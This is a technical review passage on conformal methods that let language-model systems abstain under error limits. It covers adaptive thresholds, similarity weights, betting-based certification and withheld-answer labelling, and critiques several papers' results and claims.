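Kotte tried an adaptive threshold on the transfers between datasets and reports that it missed the target in 14 of 16 runs, as the fixed threshold did. These runs aren't good evidence about adaptive conformal inference, because both the printed formula and the algorithm in the appendix lower the confidence score required for an answer after an error, which makes the system more willing to answer. The method of Gibbs and Candès makes the system less willing to answer after an error.

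### Combining similarity weights with online updates

A method can combine both ideas by adapting the level to recent errors and giving similar past questions most of the weight when it sets the threshold. Opoku and Banahene built such a method and found little benefit from the weights.

PromptShift-CRC represents each prompt as a vector and gives a past prompt at distance $d$ from the current one a weight proportional to $e^{-d^2/h^2}$, where $h$ is a chosen scale. At a distance of $h$ the weight is 0.37 of its maximum, and at $2h$ it is 0.02. If the current prompt is unlike most past ones, the method relies more on the most recent prompts, whatever their subject. After each question, the method adjusts the level using the same update as before.

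The bound on the long-run error rate is the same whatever weights the system uses, because the proof only adds up the changes in the level. Long-run coverage alone therefore can't show that one weighting scheme is better than another. Opoku and Banahene instead compared error rates just after a shift. They also checked how tight the thresholds were, because a very loose threshold produces few errors.

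They compared it with adaptive methods that use a moving window, which compute the threshold from only a fixed number of recent questions. The tests used simulated data and the outputs of small models on multiple-choice questions, common misconceptions and prompts that tend to produce toxic text. For equally tight thresholds, its average error rate after a shift was within 0.55 percentage points of the simpler method's in every setting. DtACI, an existing method that combines several step sizes, did as well or better in most settings. Even tests designed in advance to favour the similarity weights showed no consistent gain.

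The weights had one practical advantage over a moving window, which performs poorly if its length is badly chosen. PromptShift-CRC performed about as well as a window with a middling choice of length, and the operator did not have to choose one.

The models were very small by current standards (GPT-2 and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters), so similarity weights might help more with other models. Still, the result is a good reason to compare any new weighting method with a short moving window before adopting it.

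### Testing a threshold by betting

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents a test that an operator can check after every answer. Its motivating example is a hospital whose contract limits errors to 5% of released answers, where a good yearly average would not excuse a bad week.

The test works like a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that each answer accepted by a certain threshold will be right. The odds are fair if exactly a share $\alpha$ of these answers is wrong. The gambler's wealth changes by

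$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,\bigl(1 - \lambda\,(e_t - \alpha)\bigr)$$

where $e_t$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, a right answer multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and a wrong one by 0.55. If 10% of the answers are wrong, the expected factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. If more are wrong, the gambler loses on average.

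A large gain is therefore evidence that the error rate is below 10%. By Ville's inequality, if the threshold is unsafe throughout, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. For 95% confidence, the operator waits until the wealth reaches $20. Because the bound covers all times at once, the operator can check as often as they like.

With these bets, reaching $20 takes 62 right answers in a row, and one wrong answer cancels the gains from about 12 right ones. The exact binomial test needs only 29 answers without an error, but the operator has to fix the number of answers in advance. The betting test is much slower when the error rate is close to the limit. If 2% of answers are wrong, reaching $20 takes about 84 answers. If 8% are wrong, it takes about 1,260, even with the best fixed bet.

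Conformal Selective Acting runs one such game for each of 15 thresholds, sets the bet sizes from past results, and uses the most lenient threshold that has passed. Because it tests 15 thresholds, each needs more wealth to pass than it would if tested alone. In the basic version, 95% confidence requires each threshold to reach $600, or 132 right answers in a row at the bet size above.

The guarantee also assumes that a safe threshold stays safe. The basic version never retests a threshold that has passed, so a later model update could make it unsafe without changing its status. A second version cancels all certificates at scheduled times and starts the games over. Khosravi and Huo estimate that recovering from each restart takes 100 to 400 questions. They suggest restarting every 200 to 500 questions when the model changes quickly, so such a system could spend much of its time declining questions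 while it waits for a new certificate.

### Sixteen hostile orderings

Khosravi and Huo tested ten methods on questions arranged in 16 difficult orders, 12 using medical exam questions and 4 using school mathematics. They ran each order ten times. The table shows the number of orders in which at least one run exceeded the error limit, and the number in which a method declined every question in every run.

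| Method | Orders with a violation | Orders with no answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 | 9 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 9 |
| Learn then Test | 4 | 10 |
| Conformal prediction with weights | 12 | 0 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 | 0 |
| Always answering | 16 | 0 |

The new method had no violations, but in nine of the 16 orders it never answered. This contradicts the abstract's claim that it avoided both violations and complete refusal in every setting. The method's average error rate of 3.2% seems to count those nine orders as having zero errors. Over the other seven, the average would be about 7%.

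Adaptive conformal inference was bound to do badly on this test because it controls a long-run average over all questions, while the test measured errors among the answers given as the run went on. The 15 violations show that it is unsuitable for a contract like the hospital's, but they don't show that it failed to control that average.

The orders also rearrange existing test questions. They are a good test of whether a method can handle clustered errors, but they don't introduce new kinds of question or change what the model's scores mean.

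A more realistic test covered five settings and used four models that continued training between batches of questions. Conformal Selective Acting had no violations in 100 runs and answered at least half of the questions. However, the runs replayed five original sequences, and the error limits were lenient, from 15% to 40%. On one set of medical questions, the limit was 30% and the model was wrong 28.5% of the time, so it could have met the limit on average by answering everything.

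### Errors on withheld answers

All these results relied on a program that graded every answer, including those the system withheld. In most deployments, nobody knows whether a withheld answer would have been right.

A system can get stuck at a strict threshold if the operator labels only the answers that users receive. Suppose the system accepts only answers with confidence above 0.9, and a model update then makes answers with confidence of 0.7 almost always right. The operator gets no new evidence about those answers, so a more lenient threshold can never pass the test. Khosravi and Huo note that the guarantee remains valid in this case but the threshold stops moving. A system with no certified threshold gives no answers, so it would get no labels with which to start again.

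Kotte's obstruction result covers systems that learn about errors only on the questions they answer, and that face arbitrary changes in those questions. If such a system ever answers, it can't guarantee that the error rate among its answers always stays below the limit. In the proof, an adversary makes the first answer wrong, which immediately puts the error rate at 100%.

The result is correct, but the proof doesn't show that missing feedback causes the failure. The same adversary would defeat a system that got feedback on every answer it had withheld, because that system would also have to give its first answer before getting feedback on it. Kotte contrasts the result with a monitor that receives every label, but the monitor gives a different guarantee. It covers expected error rates averaged over past questions, so one wrong answer can't violate it. The monitor had no violations on the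 16 transfers between datasets, but Kotte reports that it certified none of them, so it presumably avoided violations by declining nearly every question. On two easier streams, where the target was achievable, it answered 65% to 97% of the questions.

One practical remedy is to check a random sample of all answers, including withheld ones. Khosravi and Huo prove that their test remains valid if the operator checks each answer with a known probability $\pi$ and multiplies the result of each check by $1/\pi$. Their bound on the time to certify a threshold grows by the same factor. Checking one answer in five would reduce labelling per question by 80%, but certification could take five times as many questions.

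When a system can abstain, adaptive conformal inference doesn't need labels for withheld answers, because it counts every abstention as a non-error. But it can test the safety of a more lenient threshold only by giving users the extra answers. It also depends on someone noticing the errors. If users report only half of the wrong answers they receive, the update can hold reported errors at 10% of questions while the true rate is 20%.
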